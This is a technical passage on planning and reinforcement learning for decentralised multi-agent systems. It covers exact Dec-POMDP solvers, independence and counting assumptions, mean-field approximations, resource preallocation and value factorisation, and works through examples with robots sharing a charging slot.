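The planner that works with occupancy states can also break its decisions into smaller ones. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, call this sequential central planning. The planner chooses agent 1's rule for the current step, then agent 2's, and so on, although all the agents will act simultaneously when they carry out the plan. Nothing is lost, because maximising over all the rules together gives the same result as maximising over them one after another:

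$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n} Q(\sigma, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_n) = \max_{\delta_1} \cdots \max_{\delta_n} Q(\sigma, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_n).$$

Between these choices, the planner's state also includes the actions that the rules chosen so far would select. A problem with $n$ agents and $H$ steps becomes one with about $nH$ decisions.

The benefit comes from the linear functions that make up the value function. Given one such function for everything that follows, the planner can choose an agent's action separately for each of its histories, because the state already includes the earlier agents' rules and the function accounts for the later ones. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, each agent has eight histories, so the planner makes 24 comparisons per agent for each linear function instead of searching through 43 million pairs of rules.

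Each choice now takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions. But the occupancy state still grows exponentially with the horizon, and the planner needs suitable linear functions to find a good plan. The whole problem remains NEXP-complete. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) shows that opposing players' rules can also be chosen in sequence without changing the optimal value.

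### What exact solvers achieve

The solver of Koops and colleagues from 2023 produces provably optimal joint policies. These are some of its results for problems with two agents.

| Problem | Steps | Optimal value | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised tiger | 12 | 20.76 | 762 |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 6 |
| Mars rovers | 9 | 24.32 | 160 |
| Recycling robots | 1,500 | 4,616.48 | 113 |

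In box pushing, the agents can push small boxes alone or a large one together. The rovers have to coordinate their routes between sites where they collect data. Before this solver, the longest horizons solved exactly were 6 steps for the tiger problem and 80 for the recycling robots.

The recycling problem can be solved over such long horizons because the number of groups left after clustering stays constant. Problems without this structure can be too hard to solve optimally at about ten steps, even with only two agents.

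Al-Husseini and colleagues ran the same exact method on a newer computer in 2026. Solving ten steps of the tiger problem took 271 seconds, compared with 628 in the earlier experiments. They also solved a new problem in which an aircraft and a boat move patients from aid stations to hospitals. Over eight steps, agents acting separately can earn a reward of 8.03, and finding their best policy took 156 seconds. If the agents share all their observations, they can earn 10.88, and planning takes about a second.

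### Longer horizons and larger teams

For longer horizons, planners usually have to settle for good policies rather than optimal ones. To judge how good such a policy is, they need an upper bound close to the optimal value. Oliehoek and colleagues warn that if researchers compare approximate methods only with each other, they cannot tell when all of them miss a much better policy.

In 2024, Koops and colleagues presented two algorithms. The first looks for good policies that use only each agent's last few observations, and drops less promising partial policies even if they might lead to the optimum. The second computes an upper bound on the value of the best possible policy by assuming that the agents are periodically told the true state, which keeps the number of possible beliefs manageable. For box pushing with up to 100 steps, the values of the policies found were within 1 per cent of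 the upper bound.

Peralez and colleagues' solver also handles problems with 100 steps, and problems with up to seven agents over ten steps. On box pushing with 100 steps, it found a policy with a value of 2,366 within an hour, whereas choosing both agents' rules together gave 1,895. For seven recycling robots over ten steps, it found a policy with a value of 185.5, while the version that chose all the rules together ran out of time.

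Despite the paper's title, these policies have not been proven optimal. The algorithm is guaranteed to approach the optimum only in the limit. The reported values are the best of three runs of up to an hour each, and the paper gives no upper bounds. For the tiger problem with five agents, the best policy found for four steps earned 3.84, but the best found for eight steps earned −5.43. The eight-step policy is not optimal, because playing the four-step policy twice, with left and right swapped the first time if necessary, would earn at least 7.68.

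The algorithm of Sinha and colleagues improves one agent's policy at a time. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and the memory, but guarantees only a local optimum among policies with a few memory states. The next table compares the best values that three methods found for two agents and 20 steps.

| Problem | Sequential planning (Peralez and colleagues) | Recent observations only (Koops and colleagues, 2024) | Local optimum (Sinha and colleagues) |
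|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised tiger | 30.37 | 29.12 | 31.58 |
| Box pushing | 470.43 | 474.97 | 474.25 |
| Mars rovers | 52.32 | 49.37 | 52.36 |

None of these methods is best on all three problems, and none found the optimum for the tiger problem. Playing the best three-step policy five times and then the best five-step policy earns $5 \cdot 5.19 + 7.03 = 32.98$.

Sinha and colleagues found that agents with a single memory state, who react only to their latest observation, already earn 448 over 20 steps of box pushing. In the tiger problem, such agents earn −31.77. Box pushing has many more states and observations, but its agents need much less memory. They conclude that new test problems should require more memory, not just have larger state spaces.

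## Assumptions that make large numbers of agents manageable

The solvers in the previous section handle two agents, or up to seven over short horizons. Planners who need to coordinate hundreds of agents usually assume limits on how the agents can affect each other. These assumptions can remove much of the hidden information that makes general Dec-POMDPs NEXP-complete, but the plan may be poor if they are false.

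### Agents connected only by their reward

Goldman and Zilberstein describe two robots that want to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot sees its own location but not the other's, and its moves sometimes fail. Neither robot can block, push or inform the other, so only the reward depends on both of them.

To state this exactly, split the state into one local state per agent, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. The agents have independent transitions if

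$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_i P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i).$$

Agents have independent observations if what agent $i$ observes depends only on its own action and its local state before and after that action. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that in a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, each agent knows its local state for certain. Each agent can also act optimally using only that state and the current step number.

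An agent's memory is useful only for what it reveals about things the agent cannot see. Here those things are the other agents' local states and histories, and agent $i$'s history contains no information about them:

$$\Pr(h_{-i} \mid h_i) = \Pr(h_{-i}).$$

At the last step, any given action therefore has the same expected reward after two histories that end in the same local state, so the agent can act the same way after both. One step earlier, the value of the future depends on the local states but not on how the agents reached them, so the same argument applies. The starting states must also be known or independent, which is not the case for robots that come off the same shift.

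Goldman and Zilberstein's proof that an agent can ignore its own history assumed that the other agents ignore theirs too. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) showed that the result holds whatever policies the agent's teammates follow.

Policies become much smaller as a result. An agent with two local states, two actions and ten steps has $2^{20}$ policies of this kind, about a million, compared with $2^{2046}$ if it could use its whole history. There are still exponentially many joint policies, but each is short enough that a planner can write it down and check its value in polynomial time, which puts the planning problem in NP. The problem is NP-complete because it includes Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's simple two-agent problem from 1982 as a special case.

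Stronger assumptions make planning easier still. If the team's reward is just a sum of individual rewards, each agent has its own MDP and doesn't need to coordinate with the others. The meeting problem is P-complete if there is only one possible meeting place and every move reduces the reward by the same amount, since each robot should take the quickest route.

Dibangoye and colleagues used the result to build an exact solver. Its occupancy state is a distribution over world states, without histories, so it does not grow with the horizon. For two robots meeting on an eight-by-eight grid, with 4,096 joint states, the solver found the best joint policy for 100 steps in 215 seconds. It also solved randomly generated problems with up to ten agents. The test problems included the recycling robots. Independence explains why other exact solvers can also plan over 1,000 steps for these robots. All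 histories that end in the same battery level give a robot the same belief, so clustering leaves only one group per level.

Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence makes planning easier when the agents' combined observations do not reveal the state. They conjectured that in that case the agents need their whole histories.

Independence fails when agents compete for something or handle the same object. In one of Goldman and Zilberstein's examples, two rovers push the same obstacle from opposite sides, so where each ends up depends on what the other does. The charging slot also breaks independence, because a Low robot's chance of becoming High depends on whether the other robot tries to charge too. The robot's history then matters, since a failed attempt to charge reveals the other robot's battery level. If each robot had its own charger, the transitions would be independent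 and each could follow the plan for a lone robot.

### Counting interchangeable agents

Suppose twelve agents each choose between two actions, and only the number choosing each action affects what happens. There are 495 ways for eight of them to take the first action and four the second. A model can replace all 495 joint actions with a single histogram, which lists how many agents take each action. In total, 13 histograms replace 4,096 joint actions. With $n$ agents and $m$ options there are

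$$\binom{n+m-1}{m-1}$$

histograms, a number that grows only polynomially with $n$ when $m$ is fixed.

The controller in the charger example can use this. It needs only the number of Low batteries, so for ten robots 11 counts replace 1,024 states. Its action specifies how many Low robots and how many High robots should try. For 20 robots, the transition table shrinks from $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ entries to 37,191.

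Counting is harder when the agents have separate information. In 2022, Tanya Braun and colleagues proposed a Dec-POMDP in which histograms replace both joint actions and joint observations. The model's size then grows polynomially with the number of agents, but the number of policies explodes. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) traces this to the histograms of observations, because the number of possible observations appears in the exponent of the number of policies. For twelve agents with two possible observations each, counting raises that number from 2 to 13, the number of possible histograms. Such a policy would also depend on how many teammates made each observation, which no agent can see.

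Karabulut and Braun leave each agent's own actions and observations as they are, and count how many agents follow each policy. With two actions, two observations and two steps, an agent has eight possible policies. With twelve agents, a joint policy is then a list of eight counts that add up to twelve, such as eleven agents following the first policy and one following the second. The next table compares the number of joint policies for twelve agents under each approach.

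| Steps | Listing each agent's policy | Counting actions and observations | Counting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{15}$ | 50,388 |
| 3 | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | $7 \times 10^{203}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{16}$ |

Karabulut and Braun proved that the number of counted joint policies, the time to evaluate each one and the running time of their planning algorithm all grow polynomially with the number of agents. Their result requires a fixed horizon, fixed sets of actions and observations for each agent, and a fixed number of groups of interchangeable agents. It also requires that the number of states not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

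Polynomial growth can still be very fast. In this example, the number of policy histograms grows like $n^7$ for two steps and $n^{127}$ for three. Counting also saves little in a small team, because each histogram represents at most $n!$ joint policies, or two when there are two agents. Karabulut and Braun work through the decentralised tiger problem and conclude that counting is worthwhile only with many more agents.

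Their method also assumes that, in any given state, swapping two agents' actions changes nothing. This holds in the tiger problem, where the state is only the tiger's position, but not for robots with private batteries. If robot 1's battery is Low and robot 2's is High, it matters which of them tries for the slot.

The charger robots are still interchangeable before they look at their batteries, so we can count their rules by hand for two steps. Suppose $k$ of $n$ robots try for the single slot when they are Low, and every robot works otherwise. Each try gives up 1 in reward, and each successful try adds 2 at the last step. The team's expected total is

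$$3.5n - \tfrac{k}{2} + 2\,(1 - 2^{-k}).$$

This is highest when $k$ is 1 or 2, however many robots there are. Ten robots can therefore earn 35.5, halfway between the 35 they get by always working and the controller's total of just under 36. The robots' best policies differ even though the robots are identical, because at least eight of the ten should never try.

Counting also works when a single agent plans for its own goals. *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Anonymity in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2017) applies it to interactive POMDPs, in which one agent models how the others make decisions. In the main example, police send two troops to three protest sites. The police need to predict how many peaceful and how many disruptive protesters will be at each site, but not who they are. Some actions also become irrelevant in certain situations. If both troops go to one site, they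 can calm any protest there, so the number of protesters at that site no longer matters.

Solving the ordinary interactive POMDP for five protesters over three steps took 2,480 seconds. Counting reduced this to 24 seconds, and also ignoring irrelevant actions reduced it to 18, with the same expected reward. In a traffic problem with five vehicles, the time fell from 26,970 seconds to 13. After adding a search method that discards provably inferior actions early, Sonu and colleagues computed an optimal plan for policing 2,000 protesters over four steps in just under six hours.

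These plans are optimal for the given models of the other agents, which Sonu and colleagues represent as finite-state controllers. Counting also doesn't help with long horizons. The police have nine actions and eight observations, so the search tree can grow 72-fold with each step, and no experiment went beyond five steps.

Agents are not interchangeable when the outcome depends on which of them acts. If one protester can persuade the others to go home, or one robot always wins a contested slot, that agent needs a group of its own. If every agent is different, there are as many groups as agents, and counting the agents in each group does not make the model any smaller.

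### Replacing a population with its average

A model based on counts still has a separate case for every count. A mean-field model describes the other agents only by the share in each local state and the share taking each action. The problem is called mean-field control if the agents are a team and the planner maximises their average reward, and a mean-field game if each agent maximises its own reward.

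An example with $n$ robots sharing $n/10$ charger slots shows why averages can be enough. Each robot tries for a slot with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and a random draw decides who gets the slots if there are more tries than slots. The share of robots that try is close to 1/2, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt n$, so a robot that tries for a slot has a chance of about $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ of getting one. Its chance given the actual number of rivals varies from step to step, with a standard deviation of about $0.2/\sqrt n$, which is 0.02 for 100 robots and 0.002 for 10,000.

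In a large population, a robot's own history also stops being useful. With two robots, a miss proves that the rival is now High, but with 10,000 it reveals almost nothing about how many batteries are Low. The planner can work out that share in advance. If robots try exactly when they are Low and the share of Low robots is $x_t$, at least a tenth, then

$$x_{t+1} = (x_t - 0.1) + \tfrac12 (1 - x_t).$$

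Starting from $x_1 = 0.5$, the chance of getting a slot is 0.20 at the first step, 0.15 at the second and 0.14 at the third, and it approaches 0.125. Each robot then has an ordinary two-state MDP with a known chance of getting a slot at every step. With only two robots, this simple model was wrong because that chance depended on each robot's history.

Separate information also matters less in a large population. Suppose a fifth of the robots try when they are Low, which averages one try per slot. The table shows how much the team gains over two steps compared with always working.

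| Robots | Slots | Gain if a fifth of the robots try when Low | Gain for a controller who sees every battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 982 | 1,000 |

Researchers have proved general bounds on the error of this approximation. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) compares the value of a policy in a team of $N$ identical agents with its value in the mean-field model, and shows that

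$$\sup_\pi \big| u_N^\pi - v^\pi \big| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here $u_N^\pi$ is the value for the actual team and $v^\pi$ is the mean-field value. The constant $C$ does not depend on $N$, but it grows with the square roots of the numbers of local states and actions.

The theorem requires transitions, rewards and policies to change smoothly with the population's distribution. It also requires

$$\gamma\,(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_\Pi) < 1,$$

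where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $L_P$ and $L_\Pi$ limit how strongly the transitions and the policies can respond to changes in the population. If $L_P$ is 1, the discount factor must be below 1/3 even if the policies do not respond at all. The bound therefore covers strongly connected agents only when rewards more than a few steps away hardly count.

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, extended this kind of result to teams that must also satisfy a constraint. With $|X|$ local states and $|U|$ actions per agent, the error is of order

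$$e = \frac{\sqrt{|X|} + \sqrt{|U|}}{\sqrt N}.$$

The term for actions disappears if the share of agents taking each action has no effect on rewards, transitions or the constraint. That share matters in the charger example because the number of tries determines who gets a slot. Mondal and colleagues also give a learning algorithm that solves the team's problem to within an error of order $e$, using on the order of $e^{-6}$ samples. Halving the error takes four times as many agents and up to 64 times as many samples.

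Populations with several kinds of agent can be harder to average. One bound on the approximation error in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2021) grows with the sum of $1/\sqrt{N_k}$ over the classes, where $N_k$ is the number of agents in class $k$. A class of 10,000 robots adds 0.01 to this sum, and a class of four adds 0.5. The paper proves a tighter bound for some systems.

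The averaging also fails when a shock hits everyone at once. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a robot's rivals all come off one shift and the robot comes off another, so that either all the rivals try or none does, with equal probability. The robot's chance is 0.1 if they all try and 1 if none does, which averages 0.55 instead of 0.2, however many robots there are.

*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such shocks common noise. They keep the population's distribution random even in the limit of infinitely many agents. The error of order $1/\sqrt N$ is then relative to the average given the shock, called the conditional mean. If the robots can see which shift has just ended, they can plan for each case separately. Otherwise they need a belief about the shift, but that is a belief about one hidden variable rather than about thousands of batteries.

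Averages are also unreliable when a few agents decide the outcome. With ten robots and one slot, at most two robots should try, and if the second one does, the first one's chance of getting the slot falls from 1 to 1/2.

### Dividing a limited resource in advance

A planner can limit demand for a resource to what is available instead of predicting how many rivals will try for it. *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, 2019) studies agents whose transitions and rewards are independent but who share a limited resource, such as the capacity of an electricity grid. Agent $i$ uses $c_i(s_i, a_i)$ of the resource when it takes action $a_i$ in local state $s_i$, and the agents together may use at most $L_t$ at step $t$.

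When agents share a limited resource, whether one agent may use it depends on the others' demand. Optimal planning therefore has to consider all the agents together, although each could solve its own MDP if there were no limit. Preallocation avoids this by dividing the resource beforehand. Each agent then follows a policy that stays within its share, and the agents do not need to communicate while they act.

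The shares can limit either each agent's highest possible use or its average use. Limiting average use makes the planner's problem a linear program. Let $x_{i,t}(s_i, a_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$ is in local state $s_i$ and takes action $a_i$ at step $t$. The planner chooses these probabilities to maximise the expected reward, subject to

$$\sum_i \sum_{s_i, a_i} x_{i,t}(s_i, a_i)\, c_i(s_i, a_i) \le L_t$$

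at every step. Further equations make the probabilities consistent with the transitions. A computer can solve this program in polynomial time, but the agents sometimes exceed the limit. Guaranteeing that they never do so requires yes-or-no variables for who may use the resource, and the time to find the best guaranteed allocation can grow exponentially.

The original charger example with two robots and two steps shows the difference. The linear program lets each robot try when it is Low, because this averages one try. It assumes that every try succeeds, so it predicts a total of 8, more than the 7.75 that a controller who sees both batteries can get. But both robots try a quarter of the time, and their expected total is 7.5. A guaranteed allocation, which reserves the slot for one robot, also gives 7.5 without the robots ever competing.

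In a large team, guaranteed shares can be wasteful. With 10,000 robots and 1,000 slots, reserving each slot for a particular robot adds only 500 to the team's total, because half of those robots turn out to be High and leave their slots unused. Letting 2,000 robots try for a slot when they are Low adds 982, but almost half the time there are more tries than slots.

De Nijs offers a compromise based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to be from its average. Suppose $m$ agents may each use at most one unit. If the planner keeps their average total use below

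$$L - \sqrt{\tfrac12\, m \ln(1/\alpha)},$$

the probability that they exceed $L$ is at most $\alpha$. With 1,000 slots and $\alpha = 0.05$, about 1,890 robots may try when Low, which adds about 945 to the team's total. An exact calculation would allow about 1,930. De Nijs therefore also gives a method that relaxes the reduced limit step by step until the actual risk is close to the permitted one.

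A planner can also put a price on the resource. Each agent then solves its own MDP, subtracting the price of whatever it uses from its reward. The planner raises the price if demand is too high and lowers it if some of the resource is left over. This may not settle who gets the resource. With two steps left, charging is worth 1 to a Low robot, so every Low robot wants to charge at any price below 1 and none does at any price above it. At a price of exactly 1 they are all indifferent, and the planner still has to choose among them.

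Sometimes the limit is uncertain, as when electricity comes from wind. *Preallocation and Planning Under Stochastic Resource Constraints* (de Nijs, Spaan and de Weerdt, 2018) adds the current limit to every agent's local state, so that each agent has a plan for every possible limit. This assumes all agents can see the limit, for example by reading a wind-speed sensor. The paper compares these plans with plans based on the average limit.

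In the first test, several countries must decide how large a rescue mission to send to a disaster, without time to consult each other. Between zero and four people can be rescued, and the countries learn this number only when the disaster happens. Plans with a response for each number earned significantly more than plans for the average of 1.8. The number of successful missions also exceeded the number of people to rescue less often under these plans. The method with guaranteed limits almost never exceeded that number, but it earned slightly less than the linear program and took much longer to compute.

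The second test used electric heaters that shared a varying power supply. De Nijs and colleagues limited it to three heaters so they could compute the best centralised policy for comparison. Again, planning for every possible supply came closer to the optimum than planning for the average, and the heaters exceeded the limit less often. In a nine-day simulation, communicating and replanning more often reduced violations further. Planning for every possible supply still helped when the heaters could communicate every three hours.

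An agent's own resource use can be uncertain too. *Resource Allocation for Constrained Multi-Agent Systems* (Gautier, 2023) gives the example of a robot trying to climb a hill. Each attempt uses one unit of energy and succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot needs 1.1 units on average, and three units are enough 99.9 per cent of the time, but no fixed amount is always enough. Gautier therefore develops methods that allow a small probability of exceeding the resource limit. One is an auction for agents with separate goals, who might otherwise misreport how much they need.

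De Nijs proved that dividing the resource again at every step can give arbitrarily poor results, even when agents can communicate, because they plan without considering what will happen if they are refused the resource later. He proposes an arbiter that changes the agents' chosen actions whenever they would exceed the limit. The planner simulates all the agents together with the arbiter, and each agent then computes a best response to the results. Each agent's plan therefore accounts for the chance that it will not get the resource.

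## Learning policies when the other agents are learning too

Planning requires a model, so somebody has to write down the transition probabilities or the rules that determine them. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) notes that this may be difficult or even impossible in many domains. Conditions can also change too quickly for planning. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (Hady, Hu and colleagues, 2025), classical methods for allocating resources assume that supply and demand stay nearly constant, but demand for cloud computing can jump suddenly.

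Reinforcement learning replaces the missing probabilities with experience. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, an agent keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ of the value of each action after each local history. It acts, receives a reward $r$, reaches a new history $h_i'$ and adjusts the estimate:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i', b)\Big],$$

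where $b$ runs over the actions it could take next.

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate toward the new value. If a robot values charging at 6 and its latest experience gives a value of 8, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 6.2. If a single agent sees the state, keeps trying every action in every state, and shrinks $\alpha$ at a suitable rate, its estimates converge to the optimal values.

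Learning does not change the rest of the problem. Two charger robots with private batteries still cannot average more than 7.5 over two steps, however they find their policies. The number of local histories still grows exponentially, so in larger problems a neural network estimates the values instead of a table. Amato knows of no multi-agent learning method that is guaranteed to find the best joint policy when agents see only part of the state.

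### Fixed rules, changing probabilities

Suppose the agents learn over many episodes, and let $\pi_{-i}^k$ be the other agents' policies in episode $k$. The probability of agent $i$'s next observation is then

$$P_i^k(o_i \mid h_i, a_i) = \sum_{s,\,h_{-i}} b_i^k(s, h_{-i}) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}^k(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, O_i(o_i \mid a, s').$$

The rules of the world, $P$ and $O_i$, are the same in every episode, but the other agents' policies change as they learn, and so does the belief $b_i^k$, which depends on those policies. Agent $i$'s problem is non-stationary if these changes alter its effective probabilities or rewards from one episode to the next. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequence for expected reward $J_i$. Even if agent $i$ keeps the same policy $\pi_i$, $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^k)$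 may differ from $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k+1})$.

In one example, a team of two charger robots acts for two steps, with an even chance of starting Low. Robot 1 is Low at the first step, and robot 2 changes its rule for that step between episodes.

| Robot 2's rule | Robot 1's chance of becoming High if it tries | Team's expected total if robot 1 tries | Team's expected total if robot 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
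| Never tries | 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Tries when Low | 0.75 | 6 | 6 |
| Always tries | 0.5 | 4.25 | 5 |

The charger operates the same way in every row, but robot 1's best action changes from "try" to "work". The estimates robot 1 learned while robot 2 never tried are wrong once robot 2 explores by trying at every opportunity.

This non-stationarity is a different problem from the earlier one, where a robot's battery level is not a Markov state. More memory solves the earlier problem, because the probabilities are fixed once the robot takes its whole history into account. But more memory doesn't let robot 1 predict how robot 2 will behave after robot 2's next update. If robot 2 stops learning, the non-stationarity disappears and, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out, single-agent methods are enough.

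When both robots learn at once, each can keep responding to a policy the other is about to abandon. Suppose each robot starts Low with probability 3/4. The team then earns the most, 6.25, if only one robot tries when Low. At first neither does, and the team earns 5.5. Each robot discovers that trying would help, so both switch, and the team earns 5.875. Each then discovers that leaving the slot to the other would be better, so both switch back. They can repeat this forever without reaching 6.25. Updating one robot at a time, as JESP does, would avoid the cycle, but the robots would then have to coordinate whose turn it is.

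Gradual updates also avoid it. If robot $i$ tries with probability $p_i$ when it is Low, the team expects

$$5.5 + 0.75\,(p_1 + p_2) - 1.125\, p_1 p_2.$$

If each robot repeatedly makes small changes to its own probability in whichever direction raises this total, two robots that start out identical both end up at 2/3, and the team earns 6. If they differ at all, the difference grows until one always tries and the other never does, and the team earns 6.25. Amato describes a general result by Peshkin and colleagues. If all agents follow the gradients of their own policies at the same time and on the same episodes, their combined updates equal a central learner's update of the joint policy, and under mild assumptions they converge to a local optimum. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent runs Q-learning and treats the others as part of the environment, has no such guarantee.

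A learner also has trouble telling whether a bad result came from its own choice, from chance or from a teammate's experiment. Distributed Q-learning never lowers an estimate, which amounts to attributing every bad result to a teammate. This is too optimistic when the charging slot is assigned by a random draw, because a robot that won once would keep expecting to win. Hysteretic Q-learning does lower its estimates, but with a smaller learning rate than it uses to raise them.

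### What the agents may see in training and in use

Researchers distinguish three arrangements by who has which information, and when.

| Arrangement | What the learning algorithm sees in training | What an agent's action depends on in use |
|---|---|---|
| Central training and execution | all agents' histories and actions, and the team's reward | all agents' histories |
| Central training, separate execution | the same, and possibly the state | its own history |
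| Separate training and execution | one agent's history and actions, and the team's reward | its own history |

The first arrangement treats the team as a single agent, so it needs constant communication and must choose among exponentially many joint actions. The second is the most common. It usually relies on a simulator, where the algorithm can observe every battery, and corresponds to planning for the whole team in advance. Agents that must learn while operating, without a simulator or a shared training phase, need the third.

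Extra information during training can help a team find good separate policies, but it cannot raise the value of the best ones, because the agents no longer have that information once training ends.

### Splitting a joint value into a sum

Value factorisation is one way to use central training. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), gives each agent a neural network that computes $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ from its own history, and assumes that

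$$Q(h, a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

After each step of training, the algorithm compares this sum with the team's reward plus the highest sum available at the next step, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. The highest sum is easy to find because each agent can maximise its own term. After training, each agent keeps only its own network and takes the action with the highest $Q_i$.

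The individual terms needn't be any agent's expected reward, since only their sum has to be right. But many joint payoffs can't be written as a sum of individual terms. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Bhustali and colleagues, proves this for a system with two failed machines. Suppose that one working machine keeps the system running, repairing machine 1 costs 2, repairing machine 2 costs 3, and the team loses 20 if the system stays down.

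| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does nothing | −20 | −3 |
| Agent 1 repairs | −2 | −5 |

Only agent 1 should repair. Its repair gains 18 if agent 2 does nothing and loses 2 if agent 2 also repairs, but a sum must give that repair the same value in both cases. The sum that best fits all four payoffs uses the average, a gain of 8. By the same calculation, agent 2's repair seems to gain 7. Both agents therefore repair, and the team loses 5 instead of 2.

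If the system needs both machines, repairing both is correct, but VDN's two estimated gains are still 8 and 7, so they don't distinguish the two systems. VDN has a similar problem with two Low robots at one charging slot. The team earns 5 if exactly one robot tries to use it and 4 otherwise, and the best-fitting sum gives 4.5 to every combination.

QMIX, a more flexible method, replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent must still rank its actions in the same order whatever the others do, so QMIX cannot represent the four repair payoffs either.

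Neither method necessarily leads to a bad choice, though. The calculation for VDN gives all four joint actions equal weight. If the agents already repair only machine 1 most of the time, they rarely see the case in which only agent 2 repairs, so that case counts for little. A sum can match the other three payoffs exactly, and it then ranks the right joint action first. Similarly, Amato reports that for a weighted form of QMIX, some choice of weights always lets the agents recover the optimal policy.

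### A central critic

The other main use of central training separates choosing actions from judging them. Each agent has an actor, a network that gives the probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ of each action. During training they share a critic, a network that estimates the value $Q^\pi(h, a)$ of a joint action when all agents then continue with their current policies. In the basic method, independent actors with a centralised critic (IACC), agent $i$ changes its policy in the direction

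$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^\pi(h, a)\; \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\big].$$

The critic's estimate scales the gradient that makes action $a_i$ more likely after history $h_i$. The algorithm usually subtracts the average value from this estimate first, so that better-than-average actions become more likely and worse ones less likely. It corrects the critic by comparing the critic's estimate with the reward plus its estimate for the next step. After training, the agents keep their actors and discard the critic.

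This critic takes the whole joint action as input, so it can represent the repair payoffs, but this gives the agents only limited help. Suppose robot 1 is Low and tries for the slot, and robot 2 tries whenever it is Low. An accurate central critic estimates the value of robot 1's action as 8 if robot 2 is High and 4 if it is Low. A separate critic that takes only robot 1's history as input estimates 6, the average. Robot 1 can't see robot 2's battery, so it has to act the same way in both cases, and the two critics change its policy in the same direction on average. The central critic's estimates also vary with robot 2's battery, which can make individual updates noisier.

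The Climb Game, a small game that Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows where separate actors can get stuck. The agents have nothing to observe, and both receive the reward shown.

| | Agent 1 chooses A | Agent 1 chooses B | Agent 1 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents should choose A. But while the other agent is still choosing at random, A gives an average reward of −6.3, and C is the only action with a positive average for either agent. If both start at C, agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. They then stay at B, because an agent that switches to A alone gets −30.

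Bhustali and colleagues had agents play 25 rounds of a game, for a best possible total of 275. Two central learners that choose joint actions always reached it. IACC usually ended at 175, or 7 per round, and VDN earned at most 150. DCMAC, in which the actors see everything but choose their actions separately, also settled at 175. The game has no hidden information, so hidden information cannot explain these lower totals.

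### The price of decentralisation

The main experiments in the same paper use a system of four components that wear out, each with its own agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at each step its agent can do nothing, repair it or make an imperfect inspection. Repairs cost between 30 and 90. Intervening also incurs a fixed charge of 4, which gives the agents a reason to act at the same time, and there is a penalty of 750 times the probability that the system is down. The agents minimise total cost over an infinite horizon with a discount factor of 0.8, so a cost ten steps away counts for about a tenth as much as one today.

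Bhustali and colleagues varied how many components the system needs. They trained nine learning methods ten times each and compared each method's best run with the POMDP solver's nearly optimal central plan. Seven of the methods choose each component's action separately, and two choose joint actions centrally. The table shows how far the methods' costs exceed the solver's.

| Components the system needs | Average of the seven separate methods | Best separate method | Better of the two central learners |
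|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 0.3% | about 0 | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| 1 of 4 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

When the system needs every component, each agent should keep its own component working whatever the others do. When one working component is enough, the value of a repair depends on whether another agent is also repairing, as with the two machines. The solver's plan maintains the two components that are cheapest to repair and lets the others fail. The same pattern appeared in systems of two or three components, and with a lower failure penalty and no fixed charge.

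In six of the seven separate methods, an agent's policy receives only a label identifying the agent and the probabilities that its own component is in each of the three conditions. It doesn't receive the other components' probabilities or the time. The controller doesn't need the time because it sees everything relevant, but a separate agent could use it to predict when the other agents will repair. In the seventh method, DCMAC, the actors see the probabilities for all four components. Excluding DCMAC, the average loss in the last row would be 10.9 per cent.

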